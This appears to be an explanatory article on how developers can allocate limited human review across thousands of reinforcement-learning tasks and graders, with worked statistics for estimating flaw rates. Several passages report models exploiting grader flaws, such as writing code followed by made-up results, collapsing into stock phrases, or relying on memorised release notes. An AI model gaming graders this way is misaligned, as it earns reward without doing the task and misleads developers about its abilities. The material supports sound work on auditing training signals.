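# Allocating human review across thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and graders

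## Training tasks, graders and the cost of checking them by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Developers of large language models use it to improve skills such as programming, mathematics and office work. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A single training run can draw on tens of thousands of tasks. Many graders reward some bad work or reject some good work. A person who examines a task closely can often find the fault, but people have time to examine only a small share of the tasks. Allocating human review means deciding which tasks to examine, how to divide effort between finding faults and measuring how common they are, and when to stop. Survey statisticians, test designers, lawyers searching large document collections and software inspectors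 have faced versions of this problem, and most of the available methods come from their fields.

### From task to reward

A *task* consists of a prompt, a setting for the model to work in, and a grader. The *grader*, which many papers call a verifier, is the program or model that assigns a reward to an attempt. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at a task by a model. The *pass rate* is the share of a task's rollouts that the grader marks as successful.

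One coding task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had complained that pyreverse, a pylint tool that draws diagrams of code, ignored type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The model receives the complaint and the unfixed code, and has to write the fix. The grader is a set of tests that the model never sees. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while the others already pass and must still do so. The attempt earns a reward only if every test passes.

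The pylint task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers use to measure models, not to train them. Training tasks of this kind are built the same way. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline that produced 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 pull requests (code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub). The pipeline keeps a task if at least one test fails before the human fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

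Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out how rewards change the model under a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

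Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of those with a negative one. If two of eight rollouts on the pylint task pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore avoid tasks that the model always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and task vendors for the research group Epoch AI, and several said they want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

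### False fails and false passes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a defect in the pylint grader. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which was created in the original fix but is never mentioned in the prompt. If a model makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but gives the function another name, the tests crash on import and reject the work. A correct attempt that the grader rejects is called a *false fail*. If one of the six failing rollouts above was correct, it received −0.58 where a sound grader would have given it +1.29, and training pushed the model away from a good solution. The rollouts that passed may have relied on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written, and on one of them the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes.

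A *false pass* is a wrong or cheating attempt that the grader rewards. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found one in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. The task is to send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid for a shared dinner, and the correct solution sends three. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two requests for the same money, and the grader still passed the run. Its tests matched each new request to an expected share by the receiver's name, but none counted the requests. Abrich planted this error by hand, but agents also make it. In AppWorld's own baseline runs, agents sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed attempts.

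A *flaw* is a defect in a task or grader that can cause false passes or false fails. Tasks that share grader code, a template, a source or an author form a *task family*, and one flaw may recur in many of them. For example, AppWorld builds three tasks from the dinner template, with different diners and amounts, and the duplicate request passed in all three. A single added check on the number of requests rejected the duplicate in every variant.

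### Why some errors do more harm than others

Consider first a grader that errs at random, regardless of what the attempt contains. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong attempt passes and *b* the chance that a correct one fails. A correct attempt then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong attempt earns *a*. Because the algorithm compares rollouts with their own group, only the gap between the two matters:

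J = 1 − *a* − *b*

A grader that passes 70 percent of correct attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. Training with it still favours correct attempts, but the model learns more slowly. Using a simplified model of training, Rad and colleagues derived that accuracy rises when J is above zero, stays the same when J is zero and falls when J is negative. They also derived that when J is above zero, grading errors affect how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, accuracy switched between rising and falling at J = 0, as predicted.

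Random errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the equal end point assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' fixed-length runs, the model scored 20.8 with a clean grader. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model lost less than four points on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed on 40 percent of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30 percent.

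Errors in real graders are usually *systematic*, meaning they depend on some property of the attempt that a model can learn to produce or avoid. The pylint tests, for example, reject every solution that lacks the right name. When a grader systematically passes a certain kind of wrong solution, the model produces more of that kind as training goes on, so an error that was rare at the start can become the usual case. Random errors don't have this effect because they don't favour any particular behaviour.

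Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an exact grader for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors slowed learning, as did a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format, but false passes did lasting damage. According to figures given by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6 percent with a clean grader but levelled off at 64.3 percent when the grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. A model that opened with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, whereas a model rewarded for "python" wrote program code followed by a made-up result.

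A grader's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided grader initially passed fewer wrong answers, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimating. False fails did much less harm. Even a grader that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, since one model found that it could answer in Chinese. But if a grader rejects every solution the model can produce, the pass rate is zero and the compute used on the task is wasted.

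Fewer experiments have studied naturally occurring flaws, and their results are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a language model used as a grader could wrongly reward stock opening phrases, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another case they report, weak unit tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained on the long, multi-step tasks that developers now buy. A flaw can also have a milder effect. The AppWorld duplicate earns exactly the same reward as the correct run, so training would neither teach a model to send double requests nor stop one that already did.

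To judge how much a flaw matters, a reviewer therefore has to find out which way the grader errs and whether a model could come to rely on the error. The reviewer can't determine either from the error rate alone.

### What tasks and reviews cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for especially complex software work. Simulated environments cost extra, at around $20,000 for a replica of a website and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

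Training on a task may cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain quote a figure of $2,400 in compute per task from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). This projection assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or fragment of a word) at $15 per million tokens, which makes $480, multiplied by five uses of the task across different training runs. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu put the average for frontier tasks at the time at about 100,000 tokens, which would lower the lifetime figure to $480. The $15 was the public price of a commercial model, not the cost of running it. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks and gains if laboratories pay more for them. Even if their figure is far off, they are right that a flawed task wastes compute as well as its purchase price.

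The time a review takes depends mostly on how long the task takes, because a reviewer who cannot work through a task can hardly tell whether its grader is right. *VIALS* (2026), a set of questions about life-science images, is at the low end, with experts needing 16 minutes on average to answer a question independently and justify the answer. Professional annotators for *SWE-Cycle* (2026), who checked a grader's verdicts on coding tasks, averaged one task an hour. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, two annotators carried out every task from start to finish, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Bercovich writes in *Good Benchmarks* (2026) that some of the best tasks in Terminal Bench, a coding benchmark, took the author and reviewer well over forty hours of work combined.

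An hour of expert time, even at an assumed $150, costs much less than most tasks. It is harder to get that hour from someone qualified. Bercovich reports that an earlier generation of Terminal Bench made the mistake of assigning reviewers at random, and they tidied up tasks whose underlying idea was broken. He wants reviewers who could solve the task and have also built one, since experts in a subject often fail to anticipate how a model might cheat. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is not especially hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. Careful audits also use several people per task, which multiplies the hours.

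### Where undiscovered flaws lie

After any round of review, flaws can remain in *unopened* tasks, which no person has reviewed, and in reviewed tasks where the reviewer missed them.

OpenAI has used both broad and targeted review on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed every candidate task, and the company kept only the 500 that passed. It later had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from that set that a strong model did not solve consistently, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent. That figure does not describe the whole benchmark, because these tasks were already suspect, but the original three reviewers had missed all of those flaws.

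In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers reviewed only the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and the campaign identified 249 as broken. OpenAI reports this as 34.1 percent of the benchmark, which counts the 445 unreviewed tasks as sound.

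Reviewers can estimate how many unopened tasks are flawed by checking a random sample. If they find flaws in a certain share of the sample, roughly the same share of the unopened tasks should contain flaws that they would find. A larger sample does not help with flaws that reviewers cannot see, because the estimate leaves those out. To gauge how many flaws reviewers miss, two people can review the same tasks independently. If the second finds nearly everything the first found, probably few flaws escaped both of them; if their findings hardly overlap, probably many did. This inference is weaker when reviewers tend to miss the same things.

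### A developer with 5,000 tasks

Suppose a developer has 5,000 training tasks and a budget of 400 reviews. A *review* is one person's examination of one task and its grader, so a second person examining the same task counts as a second review. If each review takes an hour, one person would need ten weeks to do all 400, and about two and a half years to review every task once.

The developer does not yet know how common flaws are or where they cluster, so it uses the first 100 reviews on tasks drawn at random from the whole set. The remaining 300 could go to tasks with suspicious reward records, tasks related to those found to be flawed, a larger random sample, or second reviews of tasks already reviewed. Under any of these plans, at least 4,600 tasks go unreviewed.

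## Reviewing one task so that the result can be counted

The developer with 5,000 tasks can estimate a flaw rate from its reviews only if every reviewer does the same work and uses the same definition of a flaw. A reviewer who skims the tests for ten minutes and one who spends an hour trying to cheat the grader will report different rates for the same tasks. The procedure below draws on recent audits of coding and agent tasks. Several of those audits used AI models as reviewers, so their success rates may not hold for human reviewers.

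### From the prompt to a suspected flaw

The reviewer starts with what the model sees, the prompt and the starting files, and lists every requirement that a correct attempt must meet. Only then does the reviewer open the hidden tests and the reference solution (a known correct answer supplied with the task). Someone who has already seen the reference solution can easily read its details into the prompt, and then fail to notice that a test requires details the prompt doesn't mention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a check of coding tasks that follows this order. An AI judge records the testable requirements before it opens the tests, then looks for the part of the grader that would catch a violation of each one.

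The reviewer then reads the grader and lists what it accepts and rejects. The grader may give a false pass if it doesn't check one of the task's requirements, as with AppWorld's uncounted payment requests. It may also give a false fail if it checks for something the task doesn't require, as with the function name in the pylint tests.

A task can leave some details unstated without being flawed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used two AI models to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, one assertion (a single check inside a test) at a time. They faulted an assertion only if neither the prompt nor the existing code gave the information needed to pass it. A naming convention that a programmer could infer from nearby code was acceptable. In one faulty task, the prompt asks for a deprecation warning without giving its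 text, but the test requires the original project's exact wording.

Next, the reviewer reads some rollouts that passed and some that failed. The graders in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arose, and judging their source code was slow and subjective. One researcher instead judged 177 model answers, and agreed with the graders on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. This kind of check covers only what models produce now, and training may lead them to exploit grader flaws that don't show up in any current rollout.

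For long agent tasks, the reviewer should examine the submitted work, not the agent's description of it. For the three best sessions in each training environment, the auditors in *Avalon-M1* (2026) rebuilt the submission from the record of edits and checked what it did. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer could earn that score.

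### Building and running a counterexample

A *counterexample* is a concrete attempt that the grader scores wrongly. Before running one, the reviewer needs to confirm with two control runs that the reference solution passes and that an attempt that does nothing fails. For tasks that agents do by typing commands, Reflection requires both results in five runs out of five. If the reference solution fails, the installation may be broken, and other verdicts from it mean little. If the attempt that does nothing passes, the reviewer has already found a flaw. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found 23 tasks with this flaw in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents.

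*Veritas* describes two ways to build a counterexample. A *near-miss* changes a correct solution slightly so that it is wrong, for instance by leaving out one step, and the grader should reject it. An *equivalent* differs from the reference solution in a way that does not matter, and the grader should accept it. Abrich's duplicate payment request is a near-miss, and a correct pylint fix that gives the function another name is an equivalent.

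A person still has to confirm that a near-miss is wrong. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, Zhang, Bai and colleagues made 133 test attempts by cutting or corrupting the work of reference solutions, and the official tests accepted 44. Manual inspection showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. The other ten, spread over six tasks, were false passes.

### Why a finding should count only after execution

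The *Veritas* audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, shows how much the number of flaws depends on the rule for counting them. An AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of grading code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected flaws. A second AI agent tried to refute them, and 158 survived. Most of the rejected findings described intended behaviour or exaggerated the harm. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of those 158. Thirty-six worked as predicted, two did not, one failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution fell short of full marks.

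The confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 tasks, or 33 percent. Including surviving findings that were not confirmed by execution raises the total to 62 tasks, or 76 percent. Many of these unconfirmed findings are probably right, because 36 of the 38 findings for which execution gave a clear answer were right. But anyone can rerun a confirmed counterexample, whereas the count of 62 depends on how strict the auditor and the refuter were. In one confirmed case, a data-processing grader compared only five totals and gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

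Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tested DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks. They removed one block of changed code at a time from each reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of the resulting patches still received full marks. When they removed single lines instead, this happened on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so *Veritas* reports the lower count. Some of the blocks may also have been harmless to remove.

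A third benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses one AI judge to score all 500 tasks against lists of facts. When the judge scored the same input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. On 47 tasks it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer, and on 100 it rejected numbers that were 4 percent off, although its instructions allow 5 percent. Some of these rejections may come from the same inconsistency. With a grader like this, the reviewer should run a counterexample several times and record how often the grader misjudges it.

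Running an alternative solution can't settle whether the prompt permits it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks in SWE-Gym had tests that rejected a reasonable fix, and they ran a rejected fix for each of those tasks. Two of the researchers judged 45 suspect assertions without seeing the audit's verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that the prompt and code left open what the assertion checked. A reviewer who reports a false fail should therefore write down which reading of the prompt the rejected solution follows, so that others can dispute that reading.

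The audit improved training. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two coding benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks.

### OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a human review that relied on ratings. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each task, for a total of 5,097 reviews. To take part, developers had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled.

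The developers used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how underspecified the problem description was and to what extent the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 0 or 1 meant minor problems, and a rating of 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the task. The developers also estimated how long the fix would take and could report other problems in free text.

OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so one objection was enough to remove a task. This rule removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague descriptions, and some for both. OpenAI then selected 500 of the roughly 540 tasks that remained, keeping as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

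This rule suits someone who wants 500 good tasks and can accept losing others, but it exaggerates the flaw rate. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound tasks, independently of the others. Then at least one of three reviewers will object to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, of the sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict. It also published the individual ratings, so others can apply a different rule.

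OpenAI re-examined part of the benchmark in 2026 and found flaws that the review had missed. One gap was that the rubric had no rating for tests that pass wrong solutions, so reviewers could report such tests only in the free-text field. *Veritas* cites a later audit that found them in 26 of the 500 tasks.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

The most direct way to measure what reviewers miss is for the organiser to plant flaws, called *seeded flaws*, in sound tasks before the tasks enter the review queue. Deleting a check from the grader creates a possible false pass, and adding a check for an unstated detail creates a possible false fail. The *detection rate* is the share of seeded tasks in which reviewers find the planted flaw. The organiser has to keep the altered tasks out of training.

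Each task with a planted error needs an unaltered copy, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted errors in 120 worked solutions to engineering problems and showed AI judges the altered and original versions separately. A catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and did not flag the original step. With human reviewers, different people should see the two versions, because anyone who saw both could find the error by comparing them.

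A small number of planted flaws gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12 planted flaws and accepted all 12 clean versions. The 95 percent interval for its detection rate runs from 55 to 95 percent.

Reviewers must not be able to tell which tasks contain planted flaws, or how many there are. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a trial with 43 planted flaws that could no longer be called blind because auditors could have derived the answer key from a public program. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI auditors given tasks with two planted flaws reported exactly one in 62 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the setting. The prompts stated that there was exactly one flaw, which may explain part of the result. Instructions for human reviewers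 should ask them to finish the procedure after finding the first flaw, and should not suggest how many flaws to expect.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The organiser can also give new reviewers tasks with natural flaws that earlier reviews confirmed, but these will tend to be the easier flaws, since somebody has already found them. Blind repeats of ordinary reviews avoid this problem because they also cover tasks in which the first reviewer found nothing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues randomly chose 79 tasks that their audit had cleared, ran the full execution procedure on them, and found flaws in two, one of them disputed. That result is compatible with a true flaw rate among cleared tasks of anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent. The same two AI models did the second check, so they would again have missed any flaws that neither can recognise.

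Reviewers also raise false alarms. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had software maintainers review AI-written code changes mixed with 47 human-written ones that their projects had accepted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes. They were judging style as well as correctness, which leaves more room for taste than an executed counterexample does.

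### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose 8 of the developer's first 100 reviews find a confirmed flaw, and seeding shows that reviewers detect 60 percent of flawed tasks. If there are no false alarms, the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, so

true rate = observed rate / detection rate = 0.08 / 0.60 ≈ 0.13

Across 5,000 tasks this is about 670 flawed tasks, compared with 400 from the uncorrected figure. False alarms pull the estimate back down. If reviewers also report flaws in a share *f* of sound tasks, and *d* is the detection rate, then

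true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If *f* is 2 percent, the estimate falls from 13 to about 10 percent. Requiring an executed counterexample should keep *f* close to zero, leaving *d* as the main unknown.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the detection rate is known. If the 60 percent comes from 12 catches among 20 seeded tasks, its 95 percent interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent. An observed flaw rate of 8 percent could then correspond to a true rate of 10 to 21 percent, and sampling error from reviewing only 100 tasks would widen that range. Twenty seeded reviews would use 5 percent of the developer's budget. The calculation also assumes that reviewers find natural flaws as often as planted ones.

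Ordinary reviews by one person can't replace this measurement. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that one inspector's counts depend only on the defect rate multiplied by the detection rate. If a reviewer finds flaws in 8 percent of tasks, the true rate could be 8 percent if the reviewer catches every flaw, or 16 percent if the reviewer misses half of them. Two independent inspectors can estimate the two rates separately, most efficiently if they record which defects they both found.

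### The review log

The log needs an entry for every review, including those that found nothing, because these supply the denominator. The dinner task might produce this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | AppWorld dinner task, with the versions of the prompt and grader |
| Reviewer and time | Reviewer A, 50 minutes, working alone |
| Requirement | One payment request to each coworker who has not paid |
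| Gap in the grader | No test counts the requests |
| Counterexample | Correct solution with the last request repeated |
| Result | Passed; saved app state shows the extra request |
| Verdict before discussion | Flawed, false pass |
| Verdict after discussion | Entered separately |
| Flaw number | Assigned when duplicates are merged |

Reviewers should enter their verdicts before they talk to each other. In *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three researchers reviewed each of 600 automatically generated science tasks under this rule. They could not see the automatic checker's verdict, and marked each criterion as pass, fail or uncertain, with a reason. A senior reviewer's decisions on unresolved cases went into a separate record. If reviewers edit their original entries after a discussion, they will seem to have agreed more than they did, and nobody can recover what each person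 found alone.

Of the 600 tasks, 573 met every criterion. The other 27 include both tasks that failed and tasks that the reviewers could not conclusively verify, so readers cannot calculate the rate of confirmed flaws from the published total. If reviewers log the two groups separately, they can report a range for the flaw rate. For example, if 100 reviews find 8 confirmed flaws and 7 tasks that nobody could run, the observed rate is between 8 and 15 percent.

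The log should also record which version of the counting rule each verdict follows. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) classified all 2,821 suspected false passes from a set of training runs. As the paper revised its written definition of a wrong program, the share that met it fell from 69 to 60 and then to 48 percent, and the paper reports all three figures. If some reviewers had used the old definition and others the new one, the combined total would not have been a valid count under either.

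When two people review the same task, someone has to decide whether they found the same flaw. One workable rule counts two findings as the same if a single change to the prompt or grader would fix both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues could use a more mechanical check, which was whether the solutions rejected by their two AI models failed the same test. They did in 810 of the 963 verdicts on which both models agreed. A loose rule merges different flaws and makes the reviewers seem to overlap more than they did, while a narrow rule has the opposite effect. The team should therefore settle the rule before reviews begin, and someone who made none of the findings should apply it.

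After findings are merged, the log should still record both the number of flaws and the number of tasks affected. AppWorld's missing check on the number of requests, for example, is one flaw in three tasks.

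## Measuring how common flaws are with a random sample

The developer should choose the first 100 tasks for review at random, giving each of the 5,000 the same chance of selection. Reviewing suspicious tasks would turn up more flaws per hour, but the developer couldn't extend the flaw rate among them to the rest, just as one can't with the rate among OpenAI's 138 suspect tasks.

The random sample also provides a baseline for judging *triage*, the ordering of tasks for review by how likely and how harmful a flaw is. If 100 random reviews find 8 flawed tasks and 100 reviews of top-ranked tasks find 24, triage has tripled the number found. If the random reviews had found 20, triage would have added little. The developer can also check how many of the 8 flawed tasks in the random sample the triage rule would have selected. If it would have selected 5, the rule catches an estimated 63 percent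 of flawed tasks, but with only 8 tasks to judge by, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31 to 86 percent.

An automatic judge could label every task, but measuring its error rates once and correcting for them from then on can give badly wrong estimates. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested that kind of correction on the success rates of four partly simulated agents. Even with the judge's average error rates known exactly, the corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, because the judge erred more on some kinds of attempt than on others and the agents differed in the attempts they made. When people labelled a random subset of attempts, the largest bias stayed below 0.3 points. The simplest version of this method averages the automatic labels and adds the average difference (human minus automatic) between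 the labels in the random subset. Poor automatic labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the evaluator draws the subset at random.

### Tasks, graders or rollouts

The meaning of a flaw rate depends on whether the developer samples tasks or graders. A sample of tasks estimates the share of tasks that are flawed, which helps the developer plan how many to repair or drop. A sample of graders is useful when a few hundred pieces of grading code score all the tasks, but the resulting rate counts a grader used in one task as much as a grader used in a thousand.

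The developer can also draw rollouts, giving each a chance of selection proportional to its reward. This measures how much of the reward went to bad work. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are flawed, and cheating raises their pass rate to 80 percent while sound tasks have a pass rate of 20 percent. With equal numbers of rollouts per task, the share of rewarded rollouts that come from flawed tasks is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17 percent

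A sample of tasks would put the problem at 5 percent, which understates its influence on training.

Checking a rollout can also take less time than reviewing a task. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three annotators examined 496 rollouts from tasks that require a model to call software tools. This took 89 hours in total, or about 10.8 minutes per rollout. However, a rollout reveals only the grading errors it triggers, while a reviewer who examines the whole task can look for others. The example below samples tasks.

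### Drawing the sample

The developer first lists every task in the training set. If the list leaves out tasks whose software failed to start, the estimated flaw rate won't cover them. The developer then puts the list in a fixed order and shuffles it with a random number generator, recording the seed (the number that starts the generator) so that others can repeat the shuffle. The first 100 tasks on the shuffled list form a *simple random sample*, meaning that every possible set of 100 tasks was equally likely to be chosen. If the developer later wants more reviews, it can continue down the same list. It should decide how many to do before seeing results, because stopping when the numbers look good biases the estimate.

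Reviewers must not replace a sampled task with one that is easier to review. Tasks that won't run or take all day to review may well be flawed more often than others, in which case replacing them would lower the measured flaw rate. Abrich followed a similar rule in an experiment on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. Of 84 scheduled pairs of runs, only 36 were complete and valid. Abrich reported the other 48 as unresolved and counted them neither for nor against the grader.

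Flaws tend to cluster in task families, but this does not invalidate the calculations below as long as the developer draws tasks one at a time from the whole list.

### An interval for 8 flaws in 100 reviews

If reviewers find 8 flawed tasks in a random sample of 100, the estimated flaw rate is 8 percent, but another sample would probably have given a different count. A *95 percent confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true rate.

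The usual textbook method takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the observed rate typically varies between samples:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of reviews, and the result is 2.7 to 13.3 percent. This method works badly when flaws are rare. If the sample contains no flaws, the interval has zero width, which implies certainty that the whole set is sound. If it contains one flaw in 100, the lower limit is negative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also showed that the method's reliability can drop abruptly. When the true flaw rate is 0.5 percent, the interval contains it for 94.5 percent of samples of 591, but only 79.2 percent of samples of 592.

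The *Wilson interval* avoids most of these problems by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. A possible rate belongs in the interval if the observed 8 percent lies within 1.96 of its standard errors. At a true rate of 4.1 percent, the standard error is about 2.0 points, and 8 percent is just within reach. At 15.0 percent, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and 8 percent is again just within reach. Solving for both limits at once, with *x* flawed tasks in *n* reviews and *z* = 1.96, gives

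(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

For 8 flawed tasks in 100 reviews, this is 0.096 ± 0.054, or about 4 to 15 percent. Across 5,000 tasks, that is roughly 200 to 750 flawed tasks. Smaller samples give wider intervals. For example, 14 flawed tasks in 49 reviews would give 18 to 42 percent.

Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's lower limit can be too high when the rate is very low. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an exact method for samples with very few defects. For one flaw in a sample of 100, the exact lower limit is 0.03 percent, compared with 0.18 percent for Wilson, while both upper limits are about 5.4 percent. The difference rarely matters to someone who mainly wants to know how high the flaw rate could be.

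Both methods account only for sampling error. The developer still has to use a measured detection rate to correct for flaws that reviewers miss.

### When the sample contains no flaws

If the first 100 reviews find nothing, the developer can still put an upper bound on the flaw rate. With a true rate of *p*, each review has a chance of 1 − *p* of finding no flaw, so *n* independent reviews all find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

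(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*. After 100 reviews without a flaw, the bound is 3 percent, or about 150 tasks in 5,000. Even if the developer used all 400 reviews in its budget and found no flaws, up to about 37 tasks could be flawed. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher upper limit for 100 clean reviews, 3.7 percent, because it also allows for error on the low side.

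Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons against concluding too much from records with no complications. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

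### How many reviews are enough

The formulas so far treat the draws as independent, as if the set of tasks were endless. Because the set is finite, each flawed task drawn leaves one fewer for later draws, which makes the sample a little more accurate. The UBC lecture *Sampling from Finite Populations* derives the size of this effect from the covariance between draws, a measure of how they vary together.

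Let σ² be the variance of a single draw, *c* the covariance between any two draws, and *N* the number of tasks. If the developer drew all *N* tasks, the total number of flaws could not vary, so *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*c* = 0, and therefore *c* = −σ²/(*N* − 1). The variance of the observed rate in a sample of *n* is then

(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*² = (σ² / *n*) × (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)

The last factor is the *finite-population correction*. For 100 tasks out of 5,000 it is 0.98, which reduces the standard error by only 1 percent. For 400 tasks the reduction is 4 percent.

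O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval*, applies the correction by replacing *n* in the Wilson formula with *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*). The developer's 100 reviews then count as about 102, and the interval narrows from 205 to 750 flawed tasks to 207 to 746. O'Neill also derives an interval for the items outside the sample, which is more useful once the developer has repaired the 8 flawed tasks it found. That interval is about 200 to 739 flawed tasks among the 4,900 unreviewed ones.

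Because the correction is so small, the precision of a sample depends almost entirely on the number of reviews. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, reports that statistics students find this very counterintuitive. To plan a sample, the developer can guess the flaw rate *p*, choose a margin of error *E*, and calculate

*n* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

This uses the textbook standard error, which is good enough for planning. For a flaw rate of 8 percent, and with the finite-population correction included, the approximate number of reviews is:

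| Margin of error | 1,000 tasks | 5,000 tasks | 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 102 | 111 | 113 |
| ±3 points | 239 | 296 | 312 |
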